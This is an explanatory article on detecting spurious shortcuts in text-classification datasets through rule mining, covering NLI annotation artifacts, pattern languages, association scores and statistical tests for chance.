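# Detecting spurious shortcuts in text-classification training data by rule mining

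## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and rules

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort product reviews into positive and negative, or flag abusive comments for a moderator. To produce a trained model, engineers collect a training set, which is a set of texts that already have labels, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions mostly match those labels. They seldom write the decision rules by hand.

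A text classifier learns from labels without the reasons behind them, so it can use any word or phrase that helps to predict the label, including one that has nothing to do with the task. If most of the spam in a training set dates from March, the classifier can learn to treat the word "March" as evidence of spam. Researchers call a simple decision rule like this a shortcut, because it works on the training data but fails when the data change.

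Rule mining is one way to look for shortcuts. It searches the training set for patterns that go with a label, writes them as readable rules, and tests whether the trained model depends on them. Rakesh Agrawal, Tomasz Imieliński and Arun Swami introduced the technique in 1993 to find regularities in supermarket sales, such as that customers who buy onions and potatoes together also tend to buy hamburger meat. In text classification, a rule links words to a label in the same way that the supermarket rule links onions and potatoes to hamburger meat.

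### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 film and book reviews, half positive and half negative. The phrase "this book" occurs in 400 reviews, and 320 of those are positive, perhaps because the book reviews came from a fan site.

The phrase is an n-gram, a run of n adjacent words. "Book" alone is a unigram and "this book" is a bigram. It is also a pattern, the broader term for anything that one can check as present or absent in a text; "the review has more than 200 words" would be a pattern too. A rule pairs a pattern with the label it predicts:

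"this book" → positive

Two numbers describe the rule. Its support is the number of training texts that contain the pattern, here 400. Its confidence is the share of those texts that carry the predicted label, here 320/400 = 0.8. Half of all the reviews are positive, so a phrase with no connection to the label would have a confidence of about 0.5. (Other scores correct for things that confidence ignores, such as how common the label is overall.)

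A spurious feature predicts the label in the data but is not a reason for the label in the task as intended. The phrase "this book" is an example, because it predicts a positive label but only gives the subject of the review. The word "excellent" would be a genuine feature, since it predicts the label and is a reason for it. A spurious correlation is the statistical link between a spurious feature and a label. A model that has learned the link between "this book" and the positive label may well label "this book is badly written" as positive.

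### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the labelled data, often a fifth, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out part. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same correlation into both parts. A held-out set of 2,000 reviews from the example would contain about 80 with the phrase "this book", and about 64 of those would be positive. A model that answers "positive" whenever the phrase appears would classify roughly 80% of the reviews containing it correctly.

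The shortcut also barely changes overall accuracy, so an engineer looking at that score would have no reason to suspect a problem. The rule gets 120 more of the 400 reviews that contain the phrase right than guessing would, which adds 1.2 percentage points of accuracy across all 10,000 reviews.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same thing with images in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position and ignored shape. On the original layout, rules based on position, size or shape would all have scored well, and no amount of testing on that layout could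 have distinguished them.

The drop can be as steep with text. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a model to detect fake news in Urdu. It classified 92.9% of held-out articles from its training collection correctly. On a second collection, half fake and half real, it was right 50.1% of the time and labelled 99.7% of the articles fake. Haroon attributes the drop to article length. In the first collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, while in the second both kinds averaged about 165. This explanation is plausible but not established. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained the model, accuracy on that collection barely changed (92.2%), so the model had other cues available. The cut also didn't remove the length cue entirely, since the average real article was already shorter than 50 words.

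### Negation in natural language inference

The best-known real case comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. To build the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI, about 550,000 pairs) and its successor MultiNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

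The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses found quick ways to produce them. One worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock by writing "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. Entailed hypotheses tended to replace a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog"), and neutral ones often added a cause or a purpose. Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis for a premise about two dogs running through a field.

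If the hypothesis reveals the label, a classifier that never receives the premise should still beat chance. Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier, a simple model based on single words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, their model did better than always choosing the most common label, and it scored 69.0% on SNLI.

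A partial-input baseline is a classifier that gets only part of each input. Its success usually indicates a regularity in how people wrote the texts, but Poliak and colleagues noticed an exception. One of their datasets has hypotheses about whether someone or something in an event was sentient, and a model can guess that "experts" were and "the campaign" was not. This guess relies on knowledge about the world, which is hard to call an artifact.

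Poliak and colleagues also scored single words, using the same fraction as confidence. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, always with the label contradiction, so it scored 1.00. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 over 108 occurrences, because sleeping rules out almost any activity in a premise. "Opposing" also scored 1.00, for entailment, but it occurred only five times. Among thousands of words, a few will reach that score by chance, so confidence is of little use unless it is read alongside support.

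Every example can be labelled correctly, so checking the labels one at a time would not reveal the problem. A negated sentence can be a valid contradiction, but Gururangan and colleagues argue that too many of the contradictions contain a negation and too few of the other hypotheses do.

The regularities are still there. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on MultiNLI and got 54.3%, close to the 2018 figure. They then tested eight current large language models on new sentence pairs, some in MultiNLI's style and some written to avoid its cues. With every noun deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs kept, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept a larger share on the cue-free pairs.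 On intact cue-free pairs, however, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they can evidently draw the inference without a cue.

Replacing the human writers does not help much either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86–96% on part of SNLI that three language models had rewritten. Those classifiers were stronger than the ones from 2018, so the figures do not prove that the machine-written data are worse.

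### Three questions about a pattern

Gururangan and colleagues also examined ordinary NLI models, which receive the premise as well as the hypothesis. They split the test pairs into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). One of the better models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers inferred that such models rely heavily on artifacts, which is consistent with the gap, but the gap would also appear if the hard pairs were more difficult for other reasons.

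Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the inference directly. They took pairs that a partial-input model labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the right answer changed. Models trained on full inputs could still use the new premise, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and its results are more mixed. Some full-input models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

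A dataset may still contain shortcuts when a classifier trained on only part of the input fails. Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, hid the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, so that neither word identified the label alone. In the most extreme version, a classifier given only one of the sentences could do no better than chance, while one given both could predict the label perfectly without doing any inference.

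So there are three questions to ask about a pattern, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

Counting shows whether a pattern correlates with the label in the data, provided that one can rule out chance. For example, 320 of the 400 reviews containing "this book" are positive. Partial-input baselines also test for correlation, but they cover all the cues in half of the input at once and don't identify any of them.

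Model reliance means that a model's prediction depends on a pattern, which only an experiment on the model can establish. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose patterns as small true-or-false programs, filter them with statistical tests, and use edited texts to find which ones a classifier relies on. They applied this method to BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models often turned into classifiers, after training both on MultiNLI. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The pattern that neither used combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio, a measure of association that equals 1 when there is no link, was 10.01, compared with 2.86 for the word "never" by itself. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model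 has learned, and two models with the same training data can rely on different patterns.

*Is the pattern spurious?* This depends on what the task is supposed to be, and people do not always agree about it. "This book" → positive and "excellent" → positive could have identical counts, and a model could rely on both to the same degree. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, describe a pipeline that mines frequent word sequences from the training set, keeps those that go with one of the model's predictions, and checks whether the prediction persists when the surrounding text changes. They leave this last question to human judges. (The "this book" example is a milder version of one of theirs, in which every book review was positive and every film review negative.)

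The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of pattern and search the training set for patterns with enough support.
2. Score how strongly each pattern goes with a label, and discard links that chance could explain.
3. Alter texts to test whether the trained model relies on the patterns that remain.
4. Plant known shortcuts in the training data, retrain the model, and measure how many of them the method finds.
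5. Decide which of the rules rest on spurious features and which on genuine ones.

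## Choosing a kind of pattern and searching for it

A search for shortcuts can find only what its pattern language can express. The pattern language is the set of patterns the program considers, such as every phrase of two to ten words or every comparison between the lengths of two sentences. A program that considers only phrases will never report that long hypotheses tend to be labeled neutral, however strong that link is in the data.

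The number of candidate patterns grows very quickly as the pattern language gets richer. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word phrases and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ four-word phrases, and phrases are about the simplest patterns after single words. Every method therefore has to skip most of the candidates, and it can miss a shortcut by skipping it, too.

### Frequent phrases

Frequent-sequence mining finds every word sequence that occurs in at least a given number of texts, called the minimum support. Most phrases occur only once or twice in a collection, so a program that listed and counted every phrase in each text would waste nearly all of its work.

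Beedkar and Gemulla (2016), in *DESQ*, describe an algorithm, DESQ-COUNT, that avoids much of the waste. It uses the fact that a phrase cannot occur in more texts than any one of its words does:

1. Count how many texts contain each word, and drop the words that fall short of the minimum.
2. Go through the texts again and list only the phrases made up entirely of the remaining words.
3. Count those phrases and keep the ones that reach the minimum.

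Suppose a phrase must occur in at least 20 reviews to count as frequent, and one review contains "this book bored Algernon senseless". These five words make ten phrases of two or more words. If "Algernon" occurs in only three reviews, none of the seven phrases that contain it can be frequent. The program can therefore skip those seven without losing a frequent phrase, and it lists only "this book", "book bored" and "this book bored".

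DESQ-COUNT slows down when each text yields many candidates, as happens when the pattern language allows gaps between words. A 20-word sentence contains 190 phrases of two or more consecutive words, but more than a million sequences if words may be skipped. Beedkar and Gemulla therefore offer a second algorithm, DESQ-DFS, which builds sequences one word at a time and abandons a sequence once too few texts can still contain it. It ran more than ten times faster than DESQ-COUNT when texts yielded many candidates. Their system also lets the user limit the size of the gaps or replace words with categories, so that one pattern can match every sentence that says a person was born in a place.

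Zhang and colleagues used DESQ-COUNT for the mining stage of DISCO. They ran it on Movies (film reviews), SST-2 (single sentences labelled by sentiment), MultiRC (questions about a passage) and CLIMATE-FEVER (queries about climate change, each with a relevant or irrelevant document). In MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, a pattern is a pair of phrases, one from each text. One CLIMATE-FEVER rule predicts "relevant" when the query contains "in the" and the document contains "climate change".

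| Dataset | Phrase length | Minimum support | Frequent sequences | Left after correlation filter | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 4–10 | 20 | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| MultiRC | 3–10 (question), 4–10 (passage) | 200 | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| SST-2 | 2–10 | 100 | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 2–10 (each text) | 200 | 272 | 79 | 77 |

The final rules are the sequences that also passed DISCO's test on altered texts.

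The length settings strongly affect these results. The final Movies rules average 4.16 words, barely above the minimum of four, so at most about 24 of the 154 can be longer. The SST-2 rules average 2.24 words, with a minimum of two. A lower minimum for Movies would probably have produced mostly shorter rules. With the stated minimum, a phrase like "this book" could not appear, yet the paper gives "this film" → negative as a Movies rule, so some runs may have used other settings. The minimum support also limits the results, since a shortcut that occurs in only 150 MultiRC texts could not appear in the table.

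DISCO's definition of a pattern allows gaps between words, but Zhang and colleagues used only consecutive words in their experiments and left efficient search for patterns with gaps to future work. Their miner could therefore find "not a good" and "not a very good" as two separate phrases, but not the pattern "not … good" that covers both.

It also matters when the search uses the labels. DISCO mines the whole training set at once and scores the phrases afterwards. Smit (2023), in *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining*, instead split a fact-checking dataset into refuted and supported claims, mined each half separately, and threw out every phrase that was frequent in both. The resulting rules include "is not a" → refuted and "There is a" → supported. The ten rules that Smit singles out as strongest all have a confidence of 100% in the data. But the procedure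 would discard a weaker shortcut like "this book" in the earlier example. That phrase occurs in 6.4% of the positive reviews and 1.6% of the negative ones, and Smit's support thresholds were well under 1%, so it would count as frequent in both halves.

### Sets of words with alternatives

People can ask about the colour of something with "what color", "what colour" or "what colors". A phrase miner treats these as three patterns and divides the support among them, and each may then fall below the minimum. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, use a language that can join them:

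what AND exactly one of (color, colors, colour)

A pattern in this language is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition requires either a single word or exactly one of a set of alternatives. The words can appear anywhere in the text and in any order.

No program could try every pattern of this form, and many of the patterns are redundant. If "how many" is associated with a label, then "how", "many" and "how many are" probably are too, and a miner that evaluates each pattern separately will report them all. Hedderich and colleagues found that some existing methods returned hundreds or thousands of patterns for this reason. Their program, PREMISE, evaluates a set of patterns as a whole, using the minimum description length principle.

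The principle is that the best description of some data is the one that lets you write the data down most briefly. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, illustrates the idea with a string that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times. A one-line program can print that string, whereas a string of the same letters in random order has no such regularity, and any program that prints it has to contain the whole string. In pattern mining, the patterns play the part of the program. The quantity to minimise is

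L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the set of patterns, and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data with their help. A pattern belongs in the set only if it saves more bits in the second term than it costs in the first.

To tie this to labels, Hedderich and colleagues imagine sending the texts to someone who already has the labels. Suppose the single word "book", like "this book" earlier, appears in 400 of 10,000 reviews, 320 of them positive. Without using the labels, the sender needs about 2,417 bits to specify which 400 reviews contain the word. Using the labels, the sender can specify 320 of the 5,000 positive reviews (1,710 bits) and 80 of the 5,000 negative ones (587 bits), for a total of 2,297 bits, which saves 120. Listing "book" as a pattern takes about 14 bits to identify it in a 20,000-word vocabulary, plus some overhead, so it is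 worth including. If the 400 reviews were evenly divided between the labels, the saving would be less than 5 bits and the word would not be included.

PREMISE starts with no patterns and builds up the set greedily. At each step it tries adding a word, pairing two words, extending a pattern by a word, or merging two patterns. It discards candidates that fail a significance test, adds the one that saves the most bits, and stops when no candidate saves any. It allows words as alternatives in a pattern only if they have similar meanings according to a pre-trained word embedding (a table that places related words near each other). This makes the search feasible, but it can miss the best set and cannot discover that two unrelated words are interchangeable in a particular dataset.

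Hedderich and colleagues tested the search on 10,000 artificial records with 1,000 possible items. They planted patterns of two to five items in about 150 records each, and 90% of those records carried the same label. They scored each method by a version of F1 that also gave credit for fragments of patterns. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported patterns that are right with the share of planted patterns that the method finds. PREMISE scored close to 1 in most settings, while two rival methods that also handled noise stayed mostly below 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. On artificial data with word frequencies like those of real text, PREMISE stayed above 0.92. These results are good evidence that the search works, but they don't show that real shortcuts take this form, because the planted patterns were of the kind that the program searches for and the test involved no trained model.

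PREMISE was designed to describe a model's errors and successes, so its labels record whether a classifier answered correctly. The same calculations would work with the task's own labels, but even the original labels can expose a shortcut. In a dataset of questions about images, PREMISE linked correct answers to questions containing "who", "took" and one of several words for a photograph. The answer to such questions is nearly always "photographer", so a model can get them right without using the image.

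### Subtrees of a grammar

Sets of words leave out how the words relate to one another. This loses important information in natural language inference, where the key feature is often that the hypothesis replaces one particular word of the premise. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) capture such replacements by describing each text as a tree.

A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences. For example, a sentence might consist of a subject phrase and a verb phrase, the subject phrase of an article and a noun, and so on down to the words. Applying the rules to a sentence gives a tree, and any branch with everything below it is a subtree. For sentence pairs, Friedman and colleagues use a grammar that generates both sentences from one tree. A leaf such as man/woman means that "man" in the premise corresponds to "woman" in the hypothesis,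 and a leaf with an empty left side means that the hypothesis adds a word.

Their method first learns a grammar from the training texts without using the labels. The program starts with 96 unnamed categories, adjusts the probabilities of the rules to make the training sentences as likely as possible, and then finds the most likely tree for each text. Next, it collects the subtrees that end in actual words, treats each one as present or absent in a text, and ranks them by how informative they are about the label. It then groups the top subtrees by the category at their root. Because all the labels share one grammar, a category means the same thing for every label, so one can compare its contents across labels.

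In the IMDb film reviews, a single category covered ratings. Low ratings such as "3/10" appeared in 429 training reviews, 96.8% of them negative, and high ratings appeared in 486, 98.8% of them positive. The same category also included letter grades ("my grade: d") and stars, which a search for numerical ratings would miss. Another category covered durations such as "90 minutes", which appeared in 1,412 reviews. Of those, 76.7% were negative, presumably because people mention a film's length when they are bored.

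The patterns in SNLI mostly concern what the crowd workers changed. Friedman and colleagues trained BERT on the same data. For each pattern, they then split the validation pairs containing it into supporting examples, which have the label the pattern predicts, and counterexamples, which don't.

| Pattern in SNLI | Example | Training pairs | Share with predicted label | BERT accuracy, supporting | BERT accuracy, counterexamples |
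|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb → contradiction | standing/sitting | 695 | 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite subject → contradiction | man/woman | 1,235 | 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective → neutral | (nothing)/tall | 1,945 | 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Copied verb → entailment | walking/walking | 1,326 | 68.4% | 98.6% | 83.6% |
| Changed article → contradiction | a/the | 15,436 | 39.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

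BERT did much worse on the counterexamples than on the supporting examples, especially for the patterns most closely tied to a label, though it still got more than half of the counterexamples right. But on QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, it did slightly better on the counterexamples to one pattern (words deleted from the first question). The figures for the strongest patterns come from very few pairs. If the validation set resembles the training set, it contains only about a dozen counterexamples to the opposite-verb rule.

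Friedman and colleagues also made new counterexamples by editing existing pairs. For example, one premise was about two black dogs, and they changed its hypothesis to say that the dogs were playing with a white ball. The colours describe different things, so there is no contradiction. They made one or more such edits to each of 281 pairs that BERT had classified correctly. For 71.1% of the pairs, BERT classified at least one edited version as a contradiction.

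Friedman and colleagues compared their patterns with simpler versions that drop the alignment between the two sentences. In general, the simpler patterns matched more pairs but were less closely tied to the label and to BERT's errors. The simpler version of man/human, for example, requires only "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis, so it also matches the pair "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human".

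The method requires a lot of computation for sentence pairs. Time and memory grow with the cube of one sentence's length multiplied by the cube of the other's, so doubling both lengths multiplies the requirements by 64. Friedman and colleagues kept only pairs in which the product of the two lengths was under 225, such as two sentences of 14 words each. About 80% of SNLI and 70% of QQP met this limit, but a question paired with a long passage would far exceed it. For single sentences, the requirements grow only with the cube of the sentence's length, and the researchers split the IMDb reviews into sentences before learning the grammar. The method also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences in a pair, which is reasonable for SNLI but less so for sentences with very different structures.

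### True-or-false tests written by a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava use small programs as patterns. The advantage is that a line of code can express properties that phrases and subtrees cannot, such as a hypothesis being much longer than its premise.

To generate candidates for MultiNLI, they took 5,000 training pairs, removed the labels, and showed the pairs to GPT-4o in batches of 40. The instructions described the task and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch that might correlate with the labels without being logically necessary for the classification. For each pattern, the model returned a description, a justification and a Python test. Hiding the labels prevents the model from fitting its proposals to them, but it doesn't make the proposals independent of earlier research. GPT-4o's training data very probably included papers about negation and word overlap in NLI, so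 it is unsurprising that the pipeline found both again.

The 625 raw candidates then went through several stages:

- Merging candidates with identical or very similar descriptions left 395.
- To repair faulty code, the pipeline ran each test on the examples it came from. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote it if not. After two rounds, 301 working tests remained.
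- A second merge combined tests only if they had similar wording and were also true of largely the same texts. This left 172.
- Statistical filters and a ranking reduced these to 10.

The last figure is ten because Ravuru and Srivastava chose to keep the top ten. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the pipeline started with 1,695 candidates and also ended with ten.

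One of the ten tests for MultiNLI predicts the label neutral. Apart from a clause that returns "false" if the premise is empty, it is:

```python
len(re.findall(r'\w+', hypothesis)) > len(re.findall(r'\w+', premise)) * 1.5
```

The rule applies when the hypothesis has more than one and a half times as many words as the premise. In the held-out data, 60% of the pairs that met this condition were neutral, compared with about a third of all pairs.

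Because the tests are code, anyone can check what they measure, which doesn't always match their descriptions. The test for "negation words in hypothesis" looks for "no", "not", "never" and similar words, but its list omits "nobody", which Gururangan and colleagues had found to be one of the clearest signs of contradiction in SNLI. The test is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "No dogs are outside" as well as "Nobody is outside".

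The wider pattern language seems to find things that single words miss. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ranked individual words by their association with the label, and the top ten were all insults. Six of their own ten tests contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which are a well-known source of shortcuts in toxicity classifiers. Together, these tests covered six of the dataset's eight identity categories.

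DESQ-COUNT finds every phrase above the minimum support, but a language model asked to propose patterns can miss some. A pattern present in 1% of texts would occur, on average, in fewer than one of the 40 examples in a batch, so the model could easily miss it. Ravuru and Srivastava also name topic and style as examples of shortcuts that are hard to write as a short test. The cost is modest, and they report fees of $1.40 for generating the MultiNLI candidates and $9.54 for the full run, including the altered texts for testing the model.

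### Features inside the classifier

To find topics and other patterns of meaning, one can look inside the trained model instead of at the text. The classifier represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild those lists from a few active units at a time. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable idea, and its activation anywhere in a text can serve as a pattern.

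Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 units, called features, and at most eight can be active for any one token. Because there are too many features to read through, their tool ranks them by how the classifier handles the texts that activate them. A user can find, for example, which features are most often active in science articles that the model mislabels as business. The features they show include one for sports statistics, one for hostages and one for Nintendo consoles. A phrase miner would need many separate phrases to capture each of these ideas.

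These patterns are much less exact than a phrase or a line of code. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and weaker activations may not fit the name. One feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also to the verb "shuttled" and to Star Trek fans. In a trial, some of the five PhD students found features they could not interpret. The rankings also show only that a feature correlates with the model's predictions, not that the model relies on it. Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure how many known shortcuts their tool would reveal.

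### What each language can express

| Pattern language | Can express | Cannot express | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent phrases (Zhang and colleagues) | Exact wording, or a pair of phrases from two texts | Alternatives, text length, word overlap; gaps, as tested | Low for consecutive words, but rises steeply with gaps |
| Sets of words (Hedderich and colleagues) | Words that occur together anywhere, with alternatives of similar meaning | Word order, lengths, which word replaces which | A few hours on ordinary hardware for 16,000 sentences |
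| Subtrees of a grammar (Friedman and colleagues) | Replaced, added and deleted words; groups of phrases with the same role | Numerical comparisons; links between sentences with very different structures | Grows with the cube of each sentence's length, which rules out long pairs |
| Tests in code (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Lengths, counts, overlap, and combinations of words | Topic and style; anything the language model fails to propose | $1.40 in fees to generate candidates from 5,000 examples |
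| Features inside the model (Kerrigan and colleagues) | Topics and meanings that the classifier represents | An exact, checkable condition on the text | Access to the model's internals, a second network to train, and people to interpret the features |

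## Scoring the link between pattern and label

A search can return hundreds or thousands of patterns, and nearly all occur slightly more often with one label than with another. A program therefore needs a score that measures how strongly a pattern is linked to a label, and a threshold below which it treats the link as chance. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same patterns quite differently.

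### Four measures of association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among the texts that contain a pattern with how common it is overall:

PMI = log₂ [ p(label | pattern) / p(label) ]

In the running example of 10,000 reviews, 80% of the reviews containing "this book" are positive, compared with 50% of all reviews. The PMI is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, and a PMI of zero would mean no link.

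PMI doesn't account for support. A phrase found in only five reviews, all of them positive, scores 1 bit, the highest score possible when half of all reviews are positive. Gururangan and colleagues used PMI to find words like "nobody" in SNLI, and kept rare words from ranking high by adding 100 to every count. With that adjustment, the five-review phrase has 105 positive reviews out of 205, and its PMI falls from 1 bit to 0.03. The PMI of "this book" falls only from 0.68 to 0.49.

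Normalised PMI (NPMI), the score used in DISCO, divides PMI by −log₂ p(pattern, label), where p(pattern, label) is the share of all texts with both the pattern and the label. For "this book" → positive, that share is 320/10,000, so the NPMI is 0.68/4.97 = 0.14. The scale runs from −1, when the pattern and the label never occur together, to 1, when neither occurs without the other.

A phrase can reach an NPMI of 1 only if it occurs in every positive review and no negative one, so rare phrases cannot score high. The highest possible NPMI is 0.22 for a phrase in 400 reviews and 0.09 for a phrase in five. A fixed cut-off therefore also sets a minimum support. With a cut-off of 0.2, a phrase in fewer than about 310 reviews would fail even if all of them were positive.

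The odds ratio also uses the texts that lack the pattern. Among reviews with "this book", the odds of a positive label are 320 to 80, or 4. Among the rest, they are 4,680 to 4,920, or 0.95, so the odds ratio is 4/0.95 = 4.2. Unlike PMI, it doesn't depend on the mix of labels. If someone duplicated every positive review, the odds ratio would still be 4.2, but the PMI would fall to 0.42. This makes it convenient for datasets in which one label is rare. But it is no better than PMI at handling low support. For the five-review phrase, it is infinite because no negative review contains the phrase.

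The z-statistic measures how far the observed share of a label is from the share one would expect with no link, in units of the variation that chance produces:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the expected share, and n is the number of texts that contain the pattern. For "this book", the chance variation is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.025 = 12.

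The table adds a third pattern, a word that appears in half of the reviews and is only slightly more frequent in positive ones.

| Pattern | Texts | Share positive | PMI (bits) | NPMI | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this book" | 400 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.14 | 4.2 | 12 |
| Rare phrase | 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.09 | infinite | 2.2 |
| Common word | 5,000 | 55% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 7.1 |

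PMI and the odds ratio rank the rare phrase first and the common word last. The z-statistic and NPMI both rank "this book" first, but the z-statistic ranks the rare phrase last, while NPMI ranks the common word last.

The rankings differ because PMI and the odds ratio measure how strong a link is, while the z-statistic measures how strong the evidence for it is. For a given share, z grows with the square root of n, so a slight imbalance in a very common word can score higher than a perfect match in a rare one. Either kind of score can mislead when used alone, because the link for the rare phrase may be a coincidence, and the link for the common word, though almost certainly real, is so weak that a model following it would be right on only 55% of the reviews containing the word.

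### Ruling out chance

If a phrase has no connection to sentiment and occurs in five reviews, the probability that all five are positive is 1/32. That is fairly small for one phrase, but a dataset contains many rare phrases. Among 2,000 such phrases, about 62 would occur only in positive reviews and another 62 only in negative ones. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) showed that standard mining programs find many patterns even in random data.

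A test at the 0.01 level wrongly flags 1% of the patterns that have no link to the label, so testing 20,000 such patterns would produce about 200 false discoveries. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the level by the number of tests. With 20,000 candidates, each pattern has to pass at 0.01/20,000, or 0.0000005, which raises the required z from 2.3 to about 4.9.

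With two equally common labels, the share that a pattern needs in order to pass is

p̂ = 0.5 + z/(2√n)

A pattern that occurs in 100 texts must therefore have the same label in just over 74% of them. In a larger collection, a pattern that occurs in 10,000 texts needs only 52.4%. "This book" and the common word pass easily. The rare phrase cannot pass, because even a phrase that always has the same label must occur at least 21 times.

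The number to divide by depends on whether the search used the labels. DISCO mines phrases without using them, so the correction only has to cover the phrases that reached the minimum support. For the 350 frequent sequences in Movies, the required z would be about 4.0. If the search did use the labels, every pattern it could have returned counts as a test, including those it discarded. With all 400 million two-word phrases that a 20,000-word vocabulary allows, the required z rises to about 6.6. A richer pattern language therefore makes the test stricter, though not by much.

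### Biased data collection

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) use a simple model of how people collect data to explain where a significant link comes from and whether a larger dataset would remove it. They assume that no single word should carry information about the label, so without bias, half of the texts that contain a given word would be positive.

Suppose someone is collecting film reviews and associates the word "amazing" with praise. The collector keeps every positive review that contains the word. On coming across a negative one, the collector discards it with probability r and draws another review instead. Of the reviews drawn that contain "amazing", half are positive and all of those stay in. The other half are negative, and a fraction 1 − r of those stay in. The share of positive reviews among those kept is

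p(y | x) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

where x means that the word is present and y that the label is positive. The replacement draws have the same proportions as the first ones, so they don't alter the result, and neither does the frequency of the word. With no bias (r = 0) the share is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. To produce the 80% of "this book", a collector would have to discard three quarters of the negative reviews that contain it. The 55% of the common word would need a rejection rate of only 18%.

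Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the result of many kinds of bias, including the habits of crowd workers who write the texts themselves. They don't suggest that people work as the model describes.

The observed share in a sample of n texts containing the word varies around p = 1/(2 − r), with variance p(1 − p)/n. (The formula that Gardner and colleagues print appears to carry an extra square. With r = 0 it gives a variance of 1/(16n), while their own z-statistic assumes 1/(4n).) More data reduces the variance but leaves p where it is. The z-statistic one would expect is therefore roughly

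z ≈ √n × r/(2 − r)

A weak bias of r = 0.1 gives a positive share of 52.6%. If the word occurs in 100 texts, the expected z is about 0.5, which is too small to distinguish the bias from chance. If it occurs in 10,000 texts, the expected z is about 5.3, which exceeds the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 candidates. The imbalance is the same in both cases, so collecting more data from the same source makes an artifact easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

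Gardner and colleagues found the same effect in SNLI. A random 24% of the training data contained far fewer significant words than the full set, as expected, because cutting n to 24% roughly halves z. They define an artifact as a statistically detectable difference, so by their definition the full set has more artifacts, although the underlying bias is the same.

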